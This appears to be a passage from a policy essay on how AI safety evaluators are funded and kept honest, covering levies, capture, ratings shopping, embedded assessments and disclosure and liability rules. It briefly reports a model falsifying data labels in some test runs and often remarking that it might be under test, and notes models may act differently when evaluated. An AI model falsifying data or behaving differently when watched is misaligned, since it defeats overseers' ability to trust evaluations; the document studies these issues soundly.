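If neither the developer nor a single customer should pay the evaluator directly, one alternative is public funding. Its supporters argue that safety evaluation is a public good. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) compares it with the work of national standards laboratories and drug regulators. The paper proposes publicly funded institutes that would maintain difficult tests, publish their methods and pay enough to attract leading experts. The law would protect the institutes from the companies whose models they test.

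The UK's AI Security Institute shows that a government can do this on a fairly large scale. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives the institute's budget as £66 million a year and its technical staff as more than 100, and says its American counterpart has far less. A public institute still needs the developer's cooperation unless the law guarantees access, and a government can cut the institute's budget or change its priorities. Kalkar and colleagues warn that salary caps and political shifts could also weaken a public body that oversees evaluators.

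Evaluators also need funding that lasts. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of evaluation in Africa, finds that grants for single projects can pay for good evaluations but don't sustain the permanent staff, computing power and access needed to keep evaluating models as they are updated. Kenya's AI safety institute has a permanent team and a mandate for several years, but there is no public record that it has computers dedicated to the work.

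With a levy, developers pay as a group. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each leading company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. For companies investing $19 billion to $100 billion, this comes to about $10 million to $50 million each. If a laboratory charges 1.4 million per test, as in the running example, one company's contribution would pay for roughly 7 to 35 tests. The levy would grow as companies spent more on AI.

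Koivula and Tlaie's fund would begin with voluntary contributions, so companies could stop contributing. Kalkar and colleagues point to the same weakness in the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's decisions about users' posts. Meta cannot take back the $130 million it put into a trust for the board, but the board relies on Meta to add more. Kalkar and colleagues prefer a compulsory levy like the one that funds the body overseeing American company auditors. Evaluators would submit plans and bid for each assignment, and a separate administrator would choose among them. A developer could not choose its own evaluator, but it could object that one had a conflict of interest or lacked qualifications.

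If developers owe a levy whether or not they test, the laboratory's bill no longer discourages uncertain developers from testing, but it also no longer deters unsafe developers from taking a weak test in the hope of passing. A deposit, or a fee for each attempt, would restore some of that deterrence.

*Frontier AI Auditing* lists other possible payers, including insurers and business customers in high-risk industries, but recommends more research instead of choosing one. It describes insurers and regulators as the most promising, because they benefit from an accurate result. If an insurer had to pay the full 400 whenever an unsafe model was released, a test of the trusted developer's model would save the insurer an average of 40, which equals the test's value to society. Koivula and Tlaie doubt that insurers can easily take on this role, because damage from AI could be global, unlike damage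 from a car accident.

Donations are available before any law or levy exists, and they let evaluators refuse developers' money. AVERI turns down cash from the leading AI companies and their executives, though it accepts free use of their models. For auditing on a larger scale, its director, Miles Brundage, has suggested pooled industry funding or a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". Koivula and Tlaie say philanthropy has filled the funding gap so far but is unpredictable and insufficient.

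Donors can have interests of their own. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, have close ties to the industry through their staff and wealthy funders. In a follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the forum's independence standard lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have also drawn political criticism for their links to effective altruism, a movement whose donors have funded much AI safety work. These ties don't show that any particular result is wrong, but an evaluator is less able to reassure people who distrust it. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that a small number of philanthropic, corporate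 and government sources provide much of the money for outside evaluations, so losing one could do a lot of damage.

None of these sources of money can create experienced evaluators quickly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January 2026 that specialised organisations and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety of the most advanced models. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading laboratory's releases at about two months. Ten companies at that pace would need 60 tests a year, and if each test took ten specialists two months, the work would occupy 100 people full time. The existing workforce could perhaps manage that, but not much more, and many of its members lack the expertise for some tests.

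### Who should order and who should fund

The table assumes that the test is worth its cost to society and that the developer and the outsider can run it for about the same price. "Large" harm means harm to people other than the developer and its customers. An evaluator counts as independent if it would stay honest even when the developer hired it. If it wouldn't, someone other than the developer has to choose the evaluator, regardless of who pays. Where a regulator orders the test, it does so by refusing to approve uncertified models.

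| Does the developer know its risk? | Harm to outsiders | Is the evaluator independent? | Who should order | Who should fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Small | Yes | Developer | Developer |
| Yes | Small | No | Developer | Developer, by a fee to a pool that picks the evaluator |
| No | Small | Yes | Developer, or customers jointly if it declines | Whoever orders |
| No | Small | No | Customers jointly | Customers, with a subsidy if too few contribute |
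| Yes | Large | Yes | Regulator | Developer |
| Yes | Large | No | Regulator | Levy on developers, with a deposit lost on failure |
| No | Large | Yes | Regulator | Developer, with public money for any shortfall |
| No | Large | No | Regulator | Compulsory levy or public money |

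## Keeping an evaluator honest when the developer pays

The certificates so far have matched the test results, even when the test was weak. But an evaluator could run a perfect test, see the model fail, and issue the certificate anyway. In the approval version, an unsafe developer gains 50 from a false pass, so it could offer the evaluator almost that much to issue one.

Many evaluators would refuse at any price. For one that weighs the offer, the answer depends on what it would lose if somebody found out. Let g be the value of the offer, d the chance that the false pass comes to light, and m the evaluator's yearly margin, meaning its income less its costs. The evaluator counts a dollar next year as worth δ dollars today, and exposure ends its business from next year on. Its future business is then worth δm/(1 − δ), and it refuses the offer if

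d × δm/(1 − δ) > g.

If m is 2, δ is 0.9 and d is 30%, the evaluator's future business is worth 0.9 × 2/0.1 = 18, and it expects to lose 0.3 × 18 = 5.4 by selling a false pass. It will turn down offers up to 5.4, but the unsafe developer can pay about nine times that amount.

Better detection alone can't close that gap, because the evaluator would lose only 18 even if every false pass were discovered. With detection at 30%, it would need a margin of about 18.5 a year to refuse an offer of 50. A fine of about 149 would also be enough, but an organisation of this size couldn't pay it. If a false pass takes three more years to be discovered, the largest offer the evaluator would refuse falls from 5.4 to 3.9, because it keeps earning in the meantime.

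Roland Strausz studied a fuller version of this problem in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (2005). Capture means the certifier serves the seller it is supposed to check. He found that honest certification requires high prices, sometimes higher than a monopolist would charge if bribes were impossible, because the certifier needs profits it is afraid to lose.

Large evaluators also have more reason to stay honest, because they have more future business to lose. An evaluator with ten clients, each bringing a margin of 2, has future business worth 180. Selling one false pass carries an expected loss of 54, so it would refuse an offer of 50. But it would sell two at once for 100, because the chance that at least one is discovered is 51%, which makes the expected loss about 92. A regulator that wants many small evaluators competing on price may therefore get evaluators that are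 less honest.

### Clients that can leave

A developer can put pressure on an evaluator without offering a bribe, by threatening to take its business elsewhere. If an evaluator fails a client's model and the client leaves, the evaluator loses that client's share of its future business. If it issues a false pass instead, it loses all its future business if caught, which happens with probability d. So it stays honest only if the client's share is smaller than d. If d is 30%, an evaluator with four equal clients expects to lose less by failing one of them than by issuing a false pass, but an evaluator with three expects to lose more.

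Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so an evaluator that specialises in them will struggle to keep each client's share of its income low. The same rule covers anything else a client supplies and could withdraw, such as access to its models. Even an evaluator that takes no money needs this access, and a company that provides half of it has a good deal of influence over the evaluator.

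### What a truthful evaluator has reason to sell

An evaluator can also be truthful and tell customers very little. In Lizzeri's 1999 model, mentioned earlier for its very low pass mark, sellers know their own quality and buyers can see who took the test. With the earlier products, worth 15, 20 and 40 and averaging 25, a monopoly certifier could give the same truthful certificate to any seller that paid just under 10. If buyers assume that a seller without a certificate has the worst product, they will pay 15 for an uncertified product and 25 for a certified one, so every seller buys the certificate. The certifier collects almost 10 from each seller, and buyers learn nothing.

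This works because sellers know their quality, so refusing the test looks like an admission of low quality. Sellers who didn't know their quality would refuse it, as they would any visible test, and the certifier would earn nothing.

*How to Sell Hard Information* (Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues, 2020) studies the case where the seller knows no more than the buyers and can take the test in secret. The certifier may charge separate fees for running the test and disclosing the result. In the running example, the ordinary developer is certain to buy a perfect test only if it costs less than 12 on average, so the certifier cannot be sure of earning more than 12.

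A certifier can raise this guaranteed income by blurring the results. Suppose it runs a perfect test for free and charges just under 20 for each certificate. It certifies 60 models in every 100 and earns just under 12 per model tested. Now suppose it introduces two grades. Forty of the safe models get an A, the other 20 get a B along with 7 of the unsafe models, and the remaining 33 fail.

1. If nobody bought a certificate, every model would sell for 30. A model with an A sells for 50, so its developer gains slightly by paying the fee.
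2. Only 20 of the other 60 models are safe, so an uncertified model now sells for 16.7.
3. A model with a B has a 20/27 chance of being safe and sells for 37. That leaves just over 17 after the fee, so developers with a B pay too.

The certifier now sells 67 certificates at the same fee and earns about 13.4 per model. Customers can no longer tell the 7 unsafe models from the 20 safe ones that get the same grade. Haghpanah and colleagues show that the best test for the certifier is even noisier, with scores spread over a continuous range. The certifier always charges for disclosure, although the test itself may be free. The researchers conclude that a certification industry's profits do not prove that its certificates make anyone better off.

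A regulator that requires an 80% chance of safety can prevent this trick by rejecting the B grade, provided it knows what the grades mean. Publishing the scores behind each grade would help customers in the same way. Neither step would remove an evaluator's temptation to award a pass when it is paid only for passes.

### The record of credit ratings

Credit rating agencies have charged the companies they rate since the 1970s. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), Jiang, Stanford and Xie studied a few years when Moody's already charged bond issuers but Standard & Poor's (S&P) still charged investors. During those years, Moody's tended to rate the same bonds higher than S&P did. After S&P started charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to about the level of Moody's, mostly for bonds that promised larger fees or had lower credit quality. S&P may have been too strict before,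 but that wouldn't explain why the size of the fee mattered.

Competition among credit rating agencies didn't fix the problem. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Becker and Milbourn found that as a third agency, Fitch, won more business, the two established agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting default. This fits Strausz's argument that an agency with less future profit to protect has less reason to be strict.

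Issuers can also get a favourable rating without corrupting anybody. Skreta and Veldkamp showed in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009) that if agencies make honest mistakes and an issuer publishes only the best rating it receives, published ratings will be too high on average. The bias is larger for complex assets because agencies disagree about them more. In *The Credit Rating Crisis* (2009), Benmelech and Dlugosz found that securities rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, as one would expect if issuers had hidden less favourable opinions.

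Shopping would quickly ruin the imperfect test from earlier, which passed 95% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones. A model certified after one test has an 83% chance of being safe. Suppose every developer secretly goes to two honest laboratories whose mistakes are independent, and shows a certificate if it gets at least one. Nearly all of the 60 safe models get a certificate, but so do about 20 of the 40 unsafe ones. The chance that a certified model is safe falls to 75%, so the regulator should stop accepting certificates.

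Printing the number of attempts on the certificate doesn't help if each laboratory knows only about the tests it ran itself. The laboratories would need to share a register of who has ordered tests. If the register were open only to them, and they printed the total on any certificate they issued, the certificate would show whether a developer had shopped around for a pass. A developer whose model failed everywhere could still stay silent, so the register wouldn't discourage secret tests as a public one might.

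### The experiment in Gujarat

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to hire and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with 473 plants over two years, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. About half the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers and the state regulator introduced three changes together: they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent independent teams to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

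Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, while the repeat measurements showed that about 59% did. Many of the reported readings fell just under the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring more honest auditors.

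The plants also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, with most of the drop coming from the worst polluters. So better audits reduced pollution even though the regulator's formal standards stayed the same.

Most of these changes correspond to a term in the honesty condition. A plant that doesn't choose or pay its auditor has no future business to offer, and repeat measurements raise the chance of detection. A fixed fee that covers the cost of proper measurement gives the auditor a margin to lose. But because the experiment introduced all the changes together, it can't show how much each one contributed.

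Repeating some AI tests would be affordable. The laboratory's bill was 1.4 in the earlier cost breakdown, so repeating a random 30% of tests would add 0.42 per model, very little compared with a social value of 40 to 60 for a perfect test. If the second team always got the right answer, the chance of detection would be 30%. That protects a small evaluator only against offers up to 5.4, so the repeats would have to be combined with random assignment or central payment.

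The assignment system would be harder to copy for AI. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors who could do roughly the same job. Only a few organisations can test the most advanced AI models, some of them specialise in a single type of danger, and each new team needs secure access. AI models, unlike smokestacks, may also behave differently when they are being tested.

### Who pays AI evaluators now

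The best-known AI evaluators try to stay independent by refusing developers' money. METR relies on donations from foundations and individuals, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones. Its rule on employee donations used to be looser. METR's founder wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to them if they didn't come from senior decision-makers and stayed below half of its funding.

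METR does accept large amounts of free computing from the companies, including the OpenAI credits described earlier, and uses them for general research as well as evaluations. This gives the companies less leverage than paying METR would, because METR could survive without the computing, although it could do much less. METR has also been careful about how it describes its work, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR has not intended to claim that it has audited anything or that it provides meaningful oversight.

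An evaluator that refuses payment can still have personal ties to developers. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee also left recently to join METR. Companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that former lab staff are well suited to evaluating models. Both points seem right, so a rule against all such ties would exclude many of the people who can do the work.

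Commercial ties are more serious. One of OpenAI's four outside assessors, Goodfire, develops tools for examining how models work inside, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, but even the prospect of a sale at that price would matter far more than any evaluation fee. Customers should probably not treat its findings as an independent certificate.

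### What evaluators ask for and what OpenAI agreed to

In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their offices, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the evaluators "employee-like access". Within a week, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control and pay that does not depend on their findings. They also want companies barred from owning or governing the evaluators or doing other significant business with them. The letter also calls for funding that continues after an unflattering report and protection from retaliatory lawsuits.

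OpenAI published its own principles four days later. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wants assessors to judge specific, testable safety claims, each with stated assumptions and limits. That should help keep evaluators honest, because an outsider can hardly prove a vague claim such as "responsibly developed" false. The principles also let laboratories fix problems before publication and request redactions. Delaying publication for repairs makes sense when attackers could exploit a flaw, but it is risky if the developer can release the model in the meantime.

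In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, with procedures for conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details the terms of one six-week pilot. The table compares them with the letter.

| Subject | The letter's condition | Transluce's terms |
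|---|---|---|
| Payment | Nothing that depends on findings | No payment, but OpenAI covers computing |
| Staff | Evaluators disclose and reduce conflicts of interest | OpenAI reviews and approves the staff |
| Access | The same as senior employees doing similar assessments | A few models and selected records; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Redactions | Time-limited, and only to protect listed interests | OpenAI can request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
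| Publication | Public release of findings and evidence | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Oversight | Prompt, unfiltered contact with the board | Unredacted findings go to a board committee, which Transluce can also contact directly |

The payment terms are good, but access and publication are weak points. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It will report which requests OpenAI refused and whether the refusals affected its conclusions.

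Apollo Research has a similar arrangement with OpenAI. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. According to terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only after establishing it independently or getting OpenAI's formal confirmation. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can say so.

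Grossman's argument applies again because of that last right. OpenAI presumably knows whether the statement is true, readers know that it knows, and confirming it takes very little effort. A refusal should therefore make readers suspicious, though not certain, because OpenAI might be protecting a trade secret and readers may not know exactly what it refused to confirm.

Critics think the limits are too tight for these arrangements to matter much. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak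 to other employees, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

By December, Apollo too was complaining, saying that OpenAI had limited its access, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Its head of research said OpenAI was treating the assignment as "one part of one model's training". Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned in September that such arrangements "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access, resources or influence on decisions.

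A developer can also weaken an evaluation by leaving too little time for it. Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of OpenAI's Astra. The model falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, in 41% to 51% of samples, it mentioned that it might be under test. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. An evaluator that wanted to please the developer could have published only the 0.17% figure.

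### When the public can't see the evidence

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much can depend on trust in the evaluator. In October 2026, METR reviewed the company's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic also showed METR examples that it withheld from the public, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

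METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up. NPR reports that the assessment worried people in the field, but they had to take METR's word for much of it.

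In the running example, suppose the test is perfect but a dishonest evaluator would pass every model. If the regulator thinks there is an 80% chance that the evaluator is honest, it expects 60 safe and 8 unsafe models out of 100 to pass, so a certified model has an 88% chance of being safe. If it thinks the chance of honesty is only 50%, it expects 20 unsafe models to pass, and a certified model's chance of being safe falls to 75%, which is too low for release. A certificate is worth nothing to the ordinary developer unless the regulator is at least 62.5% confident that the evaluator is honest.

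A bad report requires less trust in the evaluator than a good one. In this example, a bribed evaluator issues passes, so any failure must come from an honest one. METR's criticisms of Anthropic are therefore easier to believe than a clean report would be if its evidence were equally hidden. This assumes that nobody rewards evaluators for alarming findings. Some critics of the field think its donors do, and an evaluator with such donors would need to show its evidence for bad news too.

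Redactions also weaken the honesty condition, because outsiders who can't see the evidence are less likely to notice a false conclusion. If secrecy halves the chance of detection to 15%, the small evaluator resists offers only up to 2.7. The obvious remedy is to let someone else see the unredacted evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving full reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators, while the public gets a summary. A board committee is better than nobody, but it belongs to the company under review, so a second evaluator with the same access would be a better check.

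### A profession with something to lose

*Frontier AI Auditing* goes further and proposes an auditing profession overseen by an "auditor of auditors", similar to the body that supervises company auditors in the United States, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The paper also proposes requiring auditors to disclose financial ties, standardising contracts so that companies can't shop around, and imposing a waiting period on people moving between auditors and AI companies in either direction. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of checking the ones the company prefers, and conclusions would expire when the model or its safeguards changed.

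The overseer helps meet the honesty condition by raising the chance of detection, and accreditation helps by ensuring that exposure ends the evaluator's business. Without accreditation, an evaluator caught selling a pass might keep clients who also want to buy one.

Of the proposal's four levels of assurance, only the highest would let auditors rule out serious deception by the developer, and the top two are not yet feasible. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors still depend heavily on what the developer tells them, so even honest auditors could issue a false pass if the developer showed them the wrong records.

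The table lists signs that an arrangement may be captured. None of them proves it, and some have innocent explanations.

| Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|
| One developer supplies a larger share of the evaluator's income or access than the chance of exposure | Pay from a common pool, and guarantee access by contract or law |
| Part of the fee depends on a pass, or the developer might buy the evaluator | Charge a flat fee in advance, and exclude evaluators with other large deals |
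| Many results fall just on the right side of the limit | Have a second team repeat a random sample of tests |
| The developer approached several laboratories but shows one certificate | Share a register of orders, and print the total on each certificate |
| Staff move straight between evaluator and developer | Require disclosure and a waiting period in both directions |
| The evaluator can't say how redactions affected its conclusions | Write that right into the contract, and give the full evidence to a regulator or second evaluator |
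| The developer decides what to test and when to stop | Let the evaluator set the scope, and report every refused request |

The table omits a long run of passes because an honest evaluator would also produce one if developers knew their models' risk and submitted only safe ones. A regulator could test an evaluator by occasionally submitting a model deliberately trained to misbehave, without telling the evaluator. This would expose an evaluator that is careless or that passes everybody to keep its clients, but it might not expose a bribed one, which could still fail the model because nobody had paid for it to pass.

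## Choosing between voluntary testing, required publication, required testing and liability

A government can leave testing to developers, require them to publish the results of any test they run, require them to test, or hold them liable for the harm their models cause. It can also pay part of the cost of testing. If it does nothing, the earlier thresholds apply. An ordinary developer that doesn't know its risk will pay up to 12 for a secret test when nobody else in its market tests, and up to 30 to win approval. A trusted developer will pay nothing if the regulator approves its untested models. Each of the other rules changes these figures, sometimes for the worse.

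### When developers must publish their results

A duty to publish test results can stop developers from testing. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) describe the paradox that a seller will test and disclose unless disclosure is compulsory.

In this model, sellers can test for free. Without a rule requiring them to publish their results, buyers suspect that a silent seller is hiding a bad one. A seller that hasn't tested cannot prove it, so buyers treat its product as one of the worst, and it does better by testing and showing the result. With the rule, a seller with a bad result would have to publish it, so buyers believe a seller that says it hasn't tested and pay it the average price.

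The effect is stronger when tests cost money. A rule that requires developers to publish test results makes every test visible, and an uninformed developer in the market version won't buy a visible test at any price. Without the rule, every ordinary developer tests at a cost of 10 and unsafe models don't sell, so society gains 60 − 10 = 50 per model. With the rule, nobody tests, customers buy the untested models, and society loses 100 per model on average. The rule changes nothing for the ordinary developer seeking approval, because the regulator blocks its untested models anyway.

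The rule also does little harm if developers have other reasons to test. Suppose an unsafe release costs the ordinary developer L in damages and lost reputation. The developer then earns 30 − 0.4L on average if it releases its model untested, and 30 − c if it tests, publishes the result and withdraws the model after a failure. A test that costs 10 is therefore worth buying once L is above 25, even though everyone will see the result.

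Matthews and Postlewaite also ask whether buyers benefit from information that comes too late to change production. That depends on whether extra money is worth more to buyers with a bad product or a good one. If a bad product leaves them with repair bills, information helps because they will have paid less for it. If extra money is worth more to buyers with a good product, they may prefer that everybody pays the average price.

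### Why economists disagree about publication

Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concludes that voluntary disclosure gives sellers too much incentive to acquire information, such as by testing, and that sellers should have to disclose what they find.

Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, use the example of a house that may have water beneath it. Suppose the house is worth 100 if the ground is dry and 50 if it is wet, and there is a 60% chance it is dry. Without a survey, the house sells for 80. If a survey shows the ground is dry, the buyer can put up an office building, which raises the value to 120. The survey is worth 0.6 × 20 = 12 to society.

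If the seller must disclose the result, it expects 0.6 × 120 + 0.4 × 50 = 92 with a survey, 12 more than without one. It will therefore pay up to 12, exactly what the survey is worth. If it can hide a bad result and buyers don't suspect a survey, it still gets 80 for a wet house, so it will pay up to 24. The extra 12 comes from buyers who unknowingly pay 80 for a house worth 50.

Shavell reaches a different conclusion about buyers. A buyer who had to reveal that the land was worth more than it looked would have to pay more for it, and so would have less reason to find out its value.

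*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) shows that secrecy can also be useful when sellers disclose. In the model, firms sell products that may injure users, and the cost of finding out how dangerous a product is varies by firm. Consumers differ in how much they value the product, but the firm charges them all the same price, so some of the benefit of better information goes to consumers. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a firm that must publish gains only half as much from testing as society does, so it will usually test too little.

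A firm has more reason to test if it can hide bad results. It can then pass for a firm that never tested, and firms that never tested sell less because consumers suspect them of hiding something. More firms therefore test, so consumers learn of more good results, but they no longer learn of the bad ones. Polinsky and Shavell prove that society can end up better or worse off, and they found no simple condition for determining which.

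The two results differ mainly in how much of the information's value the seller keeps. Shavell's seller has all the bargaining power and keeps all of the value, so any extra incentive is wasteful. Polinsky and Shavell's firms usually keep only part. AI developers seem closer to the second case, since the developer in the running example earns 50 from a safe release worth 100 to society. But secrecy strengthens the incentive to test only if customers react to silence. Customers may not care about a danger to other people, in which case neither rule will make developers test for it.

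Bar-Gill and Porat change another assumption by letting the seller know something before it investigates. Required disclosure then no longer gives the right incentives. Owners of good houses may pay for useless surveys so that buyers don't mistake their houses for bad ones, while owners who expect bad news may avoid useful surveys.

The choice also depends on whether good or bad news is more useful. The seller will gladly share good news about the house, which lets the buyer build, but won't volunteer bad news, even though it might let the buyer repair the foundations. Safety tests are often useful for the bad news they reveal, because a dangerous flaw is easier to fix once somebody knows about it. Voluntary disclosure is therefore a poor rule for AI if customers or public authorities have to do some of the fixing.

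Bar-Gill and Porat suggest a compromise in which the seller must disclose the result, but only after the sale. An AI version might let developers keep results private for some months after release. If the ordinary developer earned half of its 50 in that time, it would pay 6 for a test when nobody else tested and 15 when everybody did, in each case half of what it would pay under full secrecy. This rule would suit faults that users can still repair when the result is disclosed, but disclosure would come too late for a model that could do its worst damage in the first week.

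All these rules depend on who can find out whether a test took place. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can, because it can subpoena documents and compel testimony, whereas a private auditor cannot certify that a firm knows nothing. Bar-Gill and Porat add that voluntary disclosure only works if a seller is allowed to lie when a buyer asks whether it has received bad news. If the law required a truthful answer, buyers could turn voluntary disclosure into compulsory disclosure simply by asking. A large customer that can demand honest answers about past tests may therefore discourage new tests.

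### When developers must test

If the regulator refuses every model without a certificate, developers no longer benefit from claiming they don't know whether their models are safe. The trusted developer, which would otherwise pay nothing for a test, will now pay up to 45. Its test is worth 40 to society and costs 10, so society gains 30 per model.

The same rule wastes money when a test costs more than it is worth to society. At a cost of 10, this happens whenever p is above 0.975. Developers will comply anyway, because release is worth much more to them than the test costs. If p is below 0.1, blocking the model without a test is cheaper.

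A testing requirement doesn't make every worthwhile test happen either. If a test costs 40, the ordinary developer will withdraw its model rather than pay, even though the test is worth 60 to society.

Developers may also look only for the dangers listed in the rule. Polinsky and Shavell note that American bicycle makers must test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test for 30 minutes of flame, but not for toxic smoke. New AI models may have dangers that nobody listed when the rule was written, and developers have no extra reason to search for them.

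#### Small developers and similar models

Many rules exempt small developers, which makes sense if the possible harm shrinks with the number of users. For a model with a hundredth of the usual benefits and harms, a perfect test is worth at most 0.8. But a small company's model could be just as useful to someone building a weapon. If G is 1 and H is still 400, releasing even a trusted developer's model untested leaves society about 39 worse off on average. A test still isn't worth 10, because a safe model would benefit society so little. The best policy is to block the model, but a size exemption would let it through.

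A threshold based on a model's abilities would match the danger better than one based on revenue or computing power. But someone would first have to check the model's abilities to find out whether it needs the full test, though this check could be much cheaper.

Exempting models similar to one that has passed can also save money, but only for a while. Suppose each small update has a 1% chance of making a safe model unsafe. After one update, a new test is worth only 4. After three, the chance that the model is safe has fallen to about 97%, and a test is worth 11.9, more than it costs. After ten, a test is worth 38. An exemption should therefore compare the new model with the last one tested. If it compared each version with the one before, a developer could completely change a model through small updates without needing another test.

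#### A weak rule that lowers safety

Even a rule that every company obeys can make products less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a company that creates a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The creator invests in safety first, the specialist adds more, and they share the revenue. The regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the creator, the specialist or both.

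Suppose two companies both add safety to the same product. Each unit of safety brings in revenue of 2, which they split equally, and a company that adds x units pays x². Without regulation, each company adds 0.5 units, so the product's safety is 1 and each company earns 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.8. The product already reaches 1, but the requirement lowers its safety to 0.8. The creator now knows that the specialist will have to reach 0.8 even without its help, so it adds no safety and earns 0.8, slightly more than before. The specialist adds the full 0.8 and earns only 0.16, which is still better than leaving the market.

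A rule for both companies can avoid this. If the creator must reach 0.6 and the finished product must reach 1.2, each company adds 0.6 and earns 1.2 − 0.36 = 0.84. Safety rises and both earn more, because each can count on the other to add its 0.6.

In this simplified calculation the revenue split is fixed, while in the full model the companies bargain over it. Laufer and colleagues find that weak rules that apply only to specialists backfire in many settings. Their model is about investment in safety, but a similar problem could arise with tests. If only the companies that adapt a model had to test it, its creator might test it less, even though the creator is better placed to find some faults.

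### When developers must pay for harm

Liability leaves the decision about testing to the developer but makes an unsafe release more expensive. Suppose the regulator approves the trusted developer's untested models, and the developer owes L in damages if a released model turns out to be unsafe. Without a test, it earns V − (1 − p)L on average. With a perfect test, it releases only safe models and earns pV − c. It therefore tests if

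(1 − p)(L − V) ≥ c.

V appears on the left because a developer that finds its model unsafe gives up the 50 it would have earned. With L at 400, the developer will pay up to 35 for the test. If the law caps damages at 100, the developer will pay only up to 5. It will buy a test that costs 10 only if damages are at least 150.

Even damages of 400 are slightly too low. H is the harm from an unsafe release minus the developer's gain of 50, so the harm to everyone else is 450. With damages of 450, the developer would pay up to 40 for the test, which equals its value to society.

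A company's wealth can cap what it pays too, since a developer with assets of 100 can't pay more than that, however much the court awards. Victims may also struggle to show which model harmed them. If they succeed only a quarter of the time, damages of 400 have the same effect on testing as damages of 100 that are sure to be paid. These limits make liability weakest for rare disasters and for harm that is hard to trace, which are among the main reasons to test advanced AI models.

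The legal standard matters as much as the amount of damages. Suppose a developer owes damages only if it knew that its model was unsafe. The trusted developer can then earn 50 by releasing the model untested, without risking damages. If it tests, it has to withdraw the unsafe models and earns only 45 − c, so the rule gives it a reason not to test.

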